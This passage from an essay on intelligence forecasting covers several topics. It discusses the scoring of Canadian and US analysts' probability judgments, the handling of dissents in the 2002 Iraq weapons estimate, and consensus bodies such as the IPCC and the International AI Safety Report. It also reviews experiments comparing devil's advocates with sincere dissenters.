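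Smith then tried a small test of his own. He listed seven important Soviet weapons systems and the estimates that had mentioned them beforehand, and concluded that no important new system had appeared in the past fifteen or twenty years without advance notice. This is a real achievement, but the test was lenient. One estimate said in October 1953 that the Soviets could develop a surface-to-air missile by 1955, but the first such missiles became operational around Moscow in 1953. Another correctly predicted heavy bombers, but was based on a single aircraft that was never seen again. Smith also included only weapons that had appeared or that he expected to appear, so he could not count false alarms. Elsewhere in the article, he acknowledged that the agencies had overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviets would have around 1961, and later underestimated the force's growth.

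### What words like "probable" do to a score

A verbal forecast has to be turned into a number before it can be scored, and the choice of number can decide the result. Suppose analysts call 100 events "probable" and 75 happen. The analysts were underconfident if "probable" means 62%, as it roughly did in Smith's office, perfectly calibrated if readers take it to mean 75%, and overconfident if readers take it to mean 85%. Words like "could" and "might" are even harder to score. Lehner and colleagues suspect that analysts honestly remember a "may" as having meant "probably" when the event occurs and "probably not" when it doesn't.

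Misreadings also matter to decision-makers. *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts that President Kennedy's military advisers told him a plan had "a fair chance". General David Gray later said they had expected people to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favorable odds.

One solution is to give probabilities as percentages. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried this in some of its reports in January 1976, after Pentagon officials had complained for years about vague language. It also added letters that graded the source material. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. A majority liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. The agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgments in one series of reports, a practice that lasted at least until August 1977 (Marchio 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*).

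The survey measured whether readers liked the numbers. Many respondents said the percentages increased their confidence in the agency's judgment, but invented percentages might have had the same effect, so these answers are not evidence that the forecasts were accurate. Readers who liked the numbers may also have been more likely to reply.

Intelligence analysts have often resisted using numerical probabilities. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, reports that Canadian analysts found them hard to calculate and worried that they would mislead. Levin (2025), in *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments*, argues that they suit events with plenty of history, like shopping habits, and become less reliable as the data get thinner. This would rule them out for most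 speculative risks. But the Canadian analysts whose forecasts did best had worked out their probabilities by judgment, so a probability can be worth scoring even if it doesn't come from a large set of past cases.

### The Canadian scores

The Canadian program began with Alan Barnes, who ran the Middle East and Africa division of the government's strategic intelligence unit. He gave his analysts a fixed list of terms and assigned each a number, so "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. The analysts recorded the numbers in internal versions of their reports but left them out of the finished ones. Barnes also tracked what happened afterwards. David Mandel, a psychologist who works for Canada's defence research agency, recalls in the magazine Policy Options telling him that Barnes's work had already set up the conditions for a study of accuracy.

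In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts had made between 2005 and 2011. In one forecast, an analyst was almost certain (90%) that distrust would prevent a country and an armed group from forming a stronger alliance. Two experts from outside the analysts' division judged whether the predicted events had happened.

The forecasts were on the right side of even odds 94% of the time. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was

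$$0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074$$

An uncertainty of 0.240 means that the more common outcome, whether "happened" or "did not happen", occurred about 60% of the time. Someone who always predicted that outcome would have been right that often, compared with 94% for the analysts. The analysts' resolution, also called discrimination, was 0.182, or 76% of the uncertainty. The best political forecasters in Tetlock's earlier research reached about 20%, on different questions. The analysts' calibration error was 0.016.

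Most of that error was underconfidence. When these analysts said 75%, the events tended to happen more often than that, and when they said 25%, less often. On average, their probabilities were 7.6 percentage points too close to 50%. The gap was larger for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policymakers. This is unusual, because people are normally most overconfident on hard questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they must defend their judgments to managers and skeptical readers. This is plausible, but the study didn't include a group of less accountable analysts for comparison.

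A consistent bias is easy to correct. Mandel and Barnes moved each forecast $f$ away from 50% with the formula

$$t = \frac{f^{a}}{f^{a} + (1-f)^{a}}$$

and found that $a = 2.2$ worked best. This turns 60% into 71% and 75% into 92%, while 50% stays the same. The typical gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies (the square root of the calibration error) fell from 12.7% to 4.2%. Discrimination did not change, because the formula leaves the forecasts in the same order, so the Brier score would improve only from 0.074 to about 0.060. Mandel and Barnes also chose the value of $a$ using the same forecasts that they then corrected. With one adjustable number and 1,514 forecasts, this probably flattered the result only a little, but the correction might still fail if the analysts or their subjects changed.

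The correction could do harm if applied to forecasts of rare disasters. To make it practical, Mandel and Barnes rounded the corrected forecasts to the nearest point on the division's own scale, which has nothing between 0% and 10%, so every 10% became 0% and every 90% became 100%. This barely affected calibration on ordinary political questions, but a body that studies catastrophes would be telling its readers that everything it considered very unlikely was impossible.

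The study also left out many of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts in the division's reports. About 16% had no number because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might", and about 20% of the rest had ambiguous outcomes. Mandel and Barnes rescored the data with each group put back in, and the Brier scores were still good. The score rose to 0.090 when they counted the ambiguous outcomes as partial or unknown, and to 0.097 when they assigned 50% to the forecasts without numbers.

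Other limits are harder to fix. The forecasts came from one division and looked about a year ahead at most, so they provide little evidence of anyone's skill at forecasting twenty years ahead. Barnes helped assess a division he had run, although outsiders judged the outcomes. Nobody else had answered the same questions, so, as Smith objected, the analysts' 94% could reflect easy questions as well as skill.

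Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tried to answer this objection with 3,622 forecasts. They translated verbal terms such as "likely" into numbers, and again found that the forecasts were underconfident but had very good calibration and discrimination. If easy questions explained the results, the reports' most prominent judgments should have scored worse than the rest, but they did just as well. Forecasts made with near certainty, which were presumably the easiest, should also have discriminated best, but they did worse than the others. These findings weaken the objection but don't rule it out, because any well-informed newspaper reader may have expected even the most prominent judgments.

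Of the 3,622 forecasts, 1,609 (44%) used language too vague to translate, compared with 16% in the division where analysts had to choose a number as they wrote. A fixed scale may have made the forecasts clearer, whether or not it made them more accurate. Mandel and Irwin (2021) reviewed about a decade of this research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. They found that accuracy was high whether or not analysts had assigned numbers, but much of it was lost when readers relied on their own interpretations of the words. The policymakers who received the Canadian division's reports never saw its numbers, so the forecasts as they understood them may have been much less accurate than the scores suggest.

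### Training and teamwork in the US tournaments

The Canadian study could not show what made the analysts accurate, because nobody had assigned them to work in different ways. A US government agency that funds intelligence research paid for a large experiment that did assign people to work in different ways. From 2011 the agency ran forecasting tournaments in which five research groups competed to predict world events. After two years one group, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead that the agency stopped funding the others.

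*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed three years of the project's data, with 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on 344 questions. The project had randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive training or not. The hour-long training covered how to use base rates, average different opinions and avoid both overconfidence and excessive caution. Team members could see each other's forecasts and were encouraged to challenge them, but did not have to agree.

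| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, mostly by making them less sure of themselves. The effect lasted the whole forecasting year. Teamwork mainly made forecasts more accurate, and without training, its effect on overconfidence was too small to be statistically significant. Forecasters in the study were still wrong 16% of the time when they said they were 100% certain.

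In studies of groups, discussion often makes people more overconfident. Moore and colleagues suspect that these teams avoided this because their members were strangers whose only goal was accuracy. Researchers at an institute also have to get along, share funding and decide on promotions, so they may benefit less from working in teams.

The questions also differed from those a risk institute faces. The agency looked for events with chances between 10% and 90%, because it considered anything outside that range too easy. Most speculative risks are less likely than 10%, at least over a single year. The experiment is strong evidence that training reduces overconfidence about uncertain political events, but it gives little evidence about whether training helps people tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

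### The prediction market

US intelligence agencies have also run an internal prediction market, in which analysts use points to buy and sell shares in the answers to questions. The price of a share serves as the group's probability. For a comparison published in 2018, researchers took 99 questions from 41 well-regarded intelligence reports and posted them on the market. The reports expressed most of their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability implied for each question. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points from the outcome, and the readers' estimates were 42 percentage points from it.

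The researchers concluded that the market was more accurate than the reports. The market had more recent information, but that seems unlikely to fully explain its advantage, which was no larger on questions posted long after the report came out and persisted when the readers took later news into account.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, objected to how the researchers had scored the reports. The readers gave their own forecast on each question before they read the report, and this could have influenced what they thought it implied. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.52. Mandel also calculated Brier scores that the researchers had not published:

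| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, adjusted for later news | 0.238 |
| Readers' own view, after reading the report | 0.150 |

Before they read the reports, five people working alone did about as well as the market. Afterwards they did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. It is hard to see why the specialists who wrote the reports would have been so much worse. Mandel's explanation is that the readers lost accuracy when they tried to extract a probability from pages of prose.

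He is probably right that the comparison shows little about how well the analysts who wrote the reports could forecast, but it does show that the reports were unclear. On 83 questions, at least two readers estimated what the report implied, and on 22 of these their estimates differed by 50 points or more. These readers were experienced analysts, and a minister would be unlikely to do better. For someone who has to act on a forecast, it makes little difference whether an error came from the analyst's judgment or the report's wording.

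Mandel recommends a simpler trial that gives the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, with some analysts stating their forecasts in words and others in numbers. Even this trial would need care, because people who volunteer for a market may already be better forecasters, and they choose which questions to answer.

The market study also shows why one agency shouldn't copy another's correction. Of the 24 forecasts that readers put at around 70%, only eight came true, so the reports' forecasts seemed too high. The Canadian formula would have raised a 70% forecast to 87%, making it worse. Mandel and Barnes had themselves warned other organizations to study their own forecasts first.

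### Does keeping score improve forecasts?

The tournament should be a good test of whether scoring helps people learn, because forecasters regularly received their Brier scores and could compare themselves with others on a leaderboard. Forecasters with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. The paper by Moore and colleagues is inconsistent about changes within a single year, reporting an improvement in one place and no evidence of improvement in another.

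Scoring may still have helped from the start, if people think more carefully when they know someone will check their answers. The tournament can't show whether it did, because all its forecasters received scores. An agency could find out by giving only half of its analysts their scores for a year and comparing the two groups on the same questions. Neither the American programs nor the Canadian one tried this.

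Senior analysts in the Canadian division were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not. Given one of each, they put the higher probability on the event that happened about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for juniors. That might reflect learning, but it might also mean the weaker analysts had left. The study calculated its correction for underconfidence after the fact and did not test whether analysts who learned of their bias made more confident forecasts.

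In 1958 Smith identified resistance to the idea of change as the source of the worst errors on the Soviet Union. In September 1962, weeks before American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, an estimate gave the impression that the Soviets would probably not put them there. Smith later thought the estimators had considered it unlikely partly because it did not fit past Soviet behavior. One case can't show that the validity studies had no effect, but a correct diagnosis by the office's own deputy head did not prevent a very similar mistake.

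There is better evidence that scores are useful for testing other practices. Moore and colleagues needed them to find that an hour of training reduces overconfidence for a year. Agencies can also use scores to test the professional standards they already enforce. *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025) studied assessments that analysts in the Dutch armed forces wrote during their training. The more rigorous assessments were right more often, though rigor was less closely related than expected to the precision of their probabilities. Strong analysts may be better at both rigor and forecasting, so to learn whether its standards improve accuracy, an agency would have to randomly assign analysts to use them, as the tournament did with training.

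## Does printing minority views in a report change its effect?

A printed minority view, meaning a judgment by some members of a body that differs from the body's official one, can warn readers of a mistake before the event, whereas scores reveal it only afterward. The best-known example in a National Intelligence Estimate is the State Department's dissent on Iraq's nuclear program in October 2002. It was mostly right, but the public could not read it before the war, and it changed few minds inside the government.

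### How an agency enters a dissent

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how a National Intelligence Estimate is written. An official at the National Intelligence Council oversees a draft and sends it to the agencies, whose experts then meet to review it. Analysts who object to a passage can try to persuade the others. If they fail, their agency may write a dissenting footnote. The text then goes to a board of agency heads, which the Director of Central Intelligence chaired in 2002. Sherman Kent wrote that the estimate belonged to the director. The agency heads could not outvote the director, but they could state their own views in footnotes.

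Dissent is socially unwelcome. In *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote*, Carlin (2005) compares footnotes to unpleasant noises at a banquet. He had been a division chief in the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), which he thinks probably dissents more often, for its size, than any other intelligence office in the world. Managers elsewhere sometimes keep quiet and hope that INR will object for them. Drafters have also reworded a passage at the last minute so that a footnote looks pointless even though the dispute remains. According to Carlin, nobody expects a footnote to change anyone's mind.

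Carlin is not neutral about his old bureau, but the Iraq estimate contains an example of the silence he describes. The Air Force dissented from the judgment that Iraq was probably building drones to deliver biological weapons. An INR analyst also disagreed but did not join the footnote, which he later attributed to the speed of the process. Readers therefore can't assume that an agency without a footnote agrees with the text.

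### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

Senators asked for the estimate in September 2002, shortly before voting on whether to authorize war. The council circulated a draft on September 23 and held one day-long meeting on September 25, and the board approved the estimate on October 1. The council skipped the usual review by outside experts. Its vice chairman later told Senate staff that the experts would only have been an "amen chorus", because nobody had different views.

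The agencies had been arguing for over a year about Iraq's attempt to buy 60,000 aluminum tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (Barstow, Broad and Gerth, 2004) reports that centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department checked this idea and considered it "credible but unlikely". The tubes Iraq wanted had walls 3.3 millimeters thick, while those in the 1950s centrifuge that the CIA cited were no thicker than 1.1 millimeters. The dimensions of the tubes Iraq wanted also exactly matched those of tubes it already used for artillery rockets.

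INR accepted the specialists' view and also rejected the broader claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), forecast in the first paragraph of its summary that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade, then directed readers to INR's dissent at the end of the summary. INR believed that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to acquire the means. But it found the evidence inadequate to show a comprehensive program, and it declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. After the invasion, investigators found no revived program.

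The main text attributed the nuclear case to "most agencies", which made the majority look stronger than it was. On the tubes, the majority was the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and two agencies that collect intelligence but do not weigh evidence from every source. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence pointed out that the four agencies that do weigh all the evidence split two to two.

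The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Its representative, who had run the department's intelligence unit for only five months, relied largely on reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. Many CIA analysts distrusted those reports. Barstow and colleagues noticed that the two agencies had reached the same conclusion, but each relied heavily on evidence that the other doubted. A reader who counted them as two independent votes would have been too confident in that conclusion.

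Someone at the drafting meeting suggested adding the uranium reports to the summary, but the official in charge left them out when INR's analyst objected. INR also put its objection in writing, in a two-page box for the nuclear section, but the council's staff split the box when they moved the discussion of the tubes to an annex. The sentence calling the uranium claims "highly dubious" ended up in the annex by mistake, about 60 pages from the claims, and INR's analysts did not notice.

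Dissents also disappeared when officials reused the material. In December 2002, CIA analysts wrote a paper criticizing Iraq's declaration about its weapons. They mentioned the tubes and the uranium but left out INR's well-known doubts. Two days later, INR asked State Department colleagues to add "reported" before a reference to the uranium in a public fact sheet, but the colleagues had already sent it for publication when the request arrived.

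### What the public read

Three days after the board approved the classified estimate, the government published an unclassified white paper with nearly the same summary. The changes mostly made the threat look more certain:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon within the decade | Probable, with a pointer to INR's dissent | Probable, with no mention of a dissent |
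| Aluminum tubes | Dissents by INR and the Energy Department | "Most" specialists favor centrifuges and "some" favor conventional weapons |
| Drones | Air Force dissent from the biological role | "Most analysts" accept the biological role |
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 tons, but "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons", with no caveat |

Officials told the committee that they never identified disputes between agencies in public documents, because a foreign government could learn which cover stories Americans found believable. This worry is reasonable in general, but it was weak in the case of the tubes, because Iraq had acknowledged making rockets from them when international inspectors visited the factory in 1996.

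Officials also said they had removed phrases like "we judge" for style, since it was unclear who "we" would be in a paper from the whole government. But a similar paper from 1998 had expressed uncertainty with words such as "probably" and "apparently". Style also doesn't explain why the warning about thin evidence on chemical weapons disappeared, or why the white paper contained a new phrase about possible biological attacks on the United States. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a committee aide said neither the CIA's director nor the council's acting chairman could say who had added the phrase.

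The committee found that the dissenters on both the tubes and the drones were widely regarded as the government's leading experts on each subject. The missing names mattered because a reader who learns only that "some" specialists disagree can't tell whether they are two junior analysts or the people who build the country's centrifuges.

The missing information may have affected the Senate's 77–23 vote for war. Senator John Kerry, who voted in favor, had not read the classified estimate. He relied on a CIA briefing and cited the public paper's statement that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, voted against, partly because he doubted the claims about the tubes. Two senators are weak evidence, and they may have voted the same way whatever they had read.

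People who knew about the dispute could also dismiss it. One administration official told the New York Times that it was "a footnote, not a split". INR sent Secretary of State Colin Powell detailed memos about errors in drafts of his February 2003 speech to the United Nations. He removed or softened some claims and told the Security Council that experts disagreed about the tubes. But he still said that Iraq had ordered them to a far higher precision than comparable American rockets required, which INR had told him two days earlier was wrong. According to the National Security Archive, the White House approved the release of a fuller version of the estimate in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

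### What nobody disputed

INR's dissent covered only the nuclear program. The estimate also stated flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and no agency dissented from that. A reader who believed every dissent would still have expected American troops to find both kinds of weapon.

The evidence that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons was poor. Tracey explains in *Trapped by a Mindset* that the biological case rested essentially on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. The chemical case rested on ambiguous satellite images and a few thin reports. Tracey lists five explanations that analysts could have compared, including one in which Iraq had neither active programs nor stockpiles. In his view, analysts seriously pursued only the explanation that Iraq was hiding weapons.

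A footnote can't correct an assumption that every agency shares, because it can only contain a view that some agency already holds. Devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue against the prevailing assessment whatever they believe, are an attempt to supply the missing view. The Kerr Group, four former senior intelligence officers whom the CIA hired to review its work on Iraq, considered the uncritical acceptance of established assumptions the most important flaw in the agencies' methods (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues 2005, *Collection and Analysis on Iraq*). They noted that an estimate brings in little independent knowledge, because the people who draft it are usually the analysts whose earlier work it draws on.

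Kerr and colleagues also found that analysts had often added appropriate caveats, but the growing need for caveats did not lead anyone to re-examine the assumptions behind the judgments. If ten reports in a row need a warning that direct evidence is missing, a manager should ask why.

The Senate committee concluded that most of the estimate's main judgments either overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. It did not blame these problems on the rush. More time might have fixed small inaccuracies, but many analysts told its staff that it would not have changed their basic conclusions.

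### How often are dissenters right?

INR's success on the nuclear question does not mean readers should usually side with dissenters. Smith noticed that important estimates attract attention mainly when they go wrong, and inquiries into those failures naturally find the dissenters who were right.

Suppose 100 estimates each contain one dissent. The majority is right in 80 and wrong in 20, and the dissenters are right in 10 of those 20, or 10% of all cases. An inquiry that looks only at the majority's failures will find that the dissenters were right 50% of the time, and a history of famous dissents will probably include only the 10 successes. A dissent with a 10% chance of being right can still justify precautions if the danger is serious, but it isn't a good reason to reject the majority's view.

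Dissenters have also been badly wrong. In September 1961, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The Air Force dissented in a footnote and put the number at about 50. The true number was below ten, so the main estimate was too high and the dissent was even further off.

No one seems to have published a count of dissents and their outcomes. Smith mentioned that many of the 1,200 to 1,500 estimates written by 1969 contained dissenting footnotes, but he did not score them. Researchers could take a random sample of declassified estimates and score the main text and the footnotes on the same questions. They would need to avoid counting related dissents as independent. For example, INR and the Energy Department were both right about the tubes, but INR had relied on the department's experts, so this was closer to one success than two.

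### The rules adopted after Iraq

Congress responded to the intelligence failures over September 11 and Iraq with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The law created a Director of National Intelligence and required the director to have someone check whether reports expressed uncertainty properly and included alternative analyses where appropriate. It also required an official, in practice an ombudsman, to hear analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure.

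The detailed rules came later, in Intelligence Community Directive 203. As Marchio recounts in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), several of the core directives that came from the law appeared in 2007 and 2008, and he led a rewrite of Directive 203 in 2014. The revised directive assigns percentage ranges to words that express probability, so "likely" means 55% to 80%. It also directs analysts to consider alternative explanations, especially when the uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious consequences.

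This rule could help where footnotes can't, because it requires analysts to consider other explanations even if no agency believes them. On Iraq, they would have had to ask whether they lacked direct evidence of chemical weapons because Iraq had no such weapons. But analysts can satisfy the rule with a token paragraph about an alternative that nobody takes seriously.

Some later public reports show disagreement much more clearly than the 2002 white paper did. In August 2021, the agencies published a summary of their views on the origin of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence. One agency favored a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence, and analysts at three others could not agree on an explanation. The summary did not name the agencies.

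The agencies' public assessment of foreign interference in the 2020 US election included a labeled minority view. The majority judged that China had not tried to change the outcome, while the national intelligence officer for cyber issues thought it had taken at least some steps against President Trump's re-election. The ombudsman had already examined complaints about this work and reported to the Senate in January 2021 that some analysts had seemed reluctant to describe China's actions as interference because they disagreed with the administration's policies.

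These cases show that the agencies now sometimes publish disagreements. They aren't evidence of greater accuracy, and the agencies' annual reviews can't provide any, because graders normally skip the accuracy standard. The rules may not last, either. Marchio traces many of them to experiments in the 1970s that later disappeared and that officials had to rediscover after 2001.

### Bodies that publish one agreed text

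At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists assess the published research, and government delegates approve the summary line by line. Agreement gives the summary authority, since a government that has approved the text can't easily dismiss it. But when the participants can't agree on a number, they may leave it out.

In its 2007 report, the panel projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s, compared with the end of the twentieth century. This range excluded rapid future changes in the flow of the ice sheets in Greenland and Antarctica. The panel's 2001 report had given a range of 9 to 88 centimeters by 2100, so a hurried reader could conclude that the worst case had become milder. The panel disclosed the exclusion in the 2007 report and added that the upper values would be 10 to 20 centimeters higher if ice loss from these changes grew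 in proportion to warming, and that still larger values were possible.

Michael Oppenheimer, who had been an author of IPCC reports, criticized this approach with Brian O'Neill and other colleagues in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). The paper accepted that consensus had helped establish the credibility of climate science, but argued that it draws attention to expected outcomes and that policymakers then become attached to the published numbers. The more extreme possibilities that a consensus leaves out may matter just as much to them. The paper recommended that when a process is poorly understood, the panel give evidence from observations, past climates and theory about as much weight as computer models.

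The panel's reason was that glaciers had recently sped up in ways that existing models did not reproduce, and the published research gave no agreed basis for projecting how much more ice they would lose. For the same reason, it declined to give a best estimate or an upper limit for sea-level rise. This was defensible, because an invented limit would have looked more reliable than it was. But 59 centimeters looks like an upper limit when people quote it without the explanation.

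A dissenting footnote would have added little, since the authors agreed that the range was incomplete. A separate estimate for the worst case would have helped more, and the panel provided something close to this in 2021. It gave a likely range for sea level rise of up to about one meter by 2100 under very high emissions, but said it could not rule out a rise approaching two meters because it was so uncertain how the ice sheets would behave.

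The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written with help from about 100 experts, describes disagreement in its main text. In the 2025 summary, the writers agreed that current AI systems could not escape human control, but noted that opinions about the next several years varied greatly. Some experts considered a loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw it as a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. The 2026 summary describes a similar disagreement about jobs. Some economists expect new work to offset the losses, and others expect automation to reduce employment and wages significantly.

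This is better than an average, which would hide the split much as a Delphi median can hide a correct minority. But "some experts" has the same weakness as "some" in the Iraq white paper, because readers can't tell how many people hold each view or what they know about the subject. Asking contributors for probabilities and publishing the full spread would partly fix this without forcing anyone to write a formal dissent. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and asked it for an annual summary report that informs policy without prescribing it. The panel could publish the spread of its members' probabilities in that report.

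## Do appointed dissenters and rival teams improve judgment?

Publishing dissents only helps if someone disagrees, so some organizations create disagreement on purpose. In experiments, groups with appointed critics usually make better decisions than groups that seek consensus, but a critic who sincerely disagrees does more to broaden people's thinking. Two well-known attempts by intelligence agencies went badly. In 1976, the CIA had a team of outside experts reassess Soviet aims, and the team was wrong on most of the points where it disagreed with the agency. In 2023, an Israeli unit was reportedly right but had no effect.

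Besides appointing a devil's advocate, an organization can set up a rival team, which gets the same evidence as the regular analysts and writes its own assessment. It can also open a dissent channel, which lets people who sincerely disagree bypass their managers and send their views to someone senior.

The Catholic Church has tried both assigned and sincere critics. In 1587 it created the office of devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood, and in 1983 it abolished the traditional office. It later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) reports that the Church listened to him and decided his argument was irrelevant.

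### Experiments with assigned and sincere critics

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) asked groups of MBA students to recommend a strategy in a business case. Some groups worked toward a consensus. In others, half the group criticized the other half's plan (devil's advocacy) or developed a plan based on opposite assumptions (dialectical inquiry). Both kinds of conflict led to better recommendations than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily.

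*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found the same pattern among middle managers who did strategic planning for a living. The conflict groups made better decisions and reconsidered their own assumptions more, but were again less willing to accept the result. With all three methods, practice improved the decisions and people's reactions to them, and shortened the meetings.

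*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that the conflict groups produced better recommendations than their average member had produced alone, while the consensus groups did not. One possible explanation is that a consensus group settles near the middle of what its members already thought.

In a 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than expert advice that nobody was assigned to challenge. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear.

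These results are encouraging, but a plan usually counted as better if judges rated it higher. The studies also compared having assigned critics with having none, so they can't show whether people who really disagree would help an organization more.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested this. In her first experiment, which she describes in Spirituality & Health, four people sat at a table separated by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. All favored low compensation, under $150,000. Each participant then read arguments that appeared to come from the other three but that the researchers had written in advance. In some groups, one of the three argued for a high award. The arguments were identical whether participants believed that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

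Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more reasons for their original view.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. An accomplice typed the same script each time. Participants then suggested solutions to a management problem, and those who had faced the sincere dissenter did best. The advocate known to agree with the assigned position was no more effective than the other two, which suggests that devil's advocates aren't less effective just because people don't know what they really think.

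This result is striking because that advocate differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to speak. But Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she ran the experiments, so a replication by someone with no stake in the question would be useful. She also measured the thoughts and solutions people produced, and having more ideas doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate.

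In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, one of whom was the right choice. Each member had only part of the information, and nobody could identify the best candidate without pooling it. Groups whose members all started out favoring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that started out divided did better, even if no member had initially favored the right candidate, and better still if one had.

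A dissenter can be useful without being right, because disagreement gets people to bring up information they would otherwise keep to themselves. This gives research institutes a reason to have staff write down their own estimates before a meeting. Any disagreement this reveals is sincere, and nobody has to be assigned to dissent.

### Arguing with oneself on paper

Another approach makes each analyst consider the alternatives, without relying on a critic. The best-known method is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA developed and American and British government handbooks recommend. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates in each cell how consistent the evidence is with the hypothesis. The most likely hypothesis is supposed to be the one with the least evidence against it. Evidence in favor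 doesn't count, because the method is meant to stop people from collecting support for what they already believe.

This rule can give strange answers. A hypothesis with four strong pieces of evidence for it and one strong piece against it loses to a hypothesis with no evidence for it and one weak piece against it.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization. Half of them, chosen at random, had a half-day of training in the method and then used it. The others worked however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They were given the size of each tribe, 12 clues about the man, such as the languages he spoke, and how common each trait was in each tribe. The man most likely belonged to the Conda tribe, with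 a probability of 46%.

| What the analysts did | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered how well each clue separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether different assumptions would change the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes (the base rates) | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

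The trained analysts did several sensible things more often than the others, but their accuracy was only slightly higher, at 36% compared with 33%. Guessing would have given 25%.

Their neglect of base rates may explain part of this. The Acanda tribe made up 5% of the population and had a final probability of 8%, so the clues multiplied its probability by 1.6. The Conda made up 30% and ended at 46%, a factor of about 1.5. An analyst who ignored the tribes' sizes would therefore have found the Acanda about as likely as the Conda, when the Conda were almost six times as likely. The method has no step for base rates, and 22 of the 25 trained analysts left them out.

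The same analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. The four numbers should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Adjusting each analyst's numbers to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%. This improvement is little evidence of the analysts' skill, since the same adjustment improved random numbers by about as much, but the adjustment takes almost no effort and helped more than the training did.

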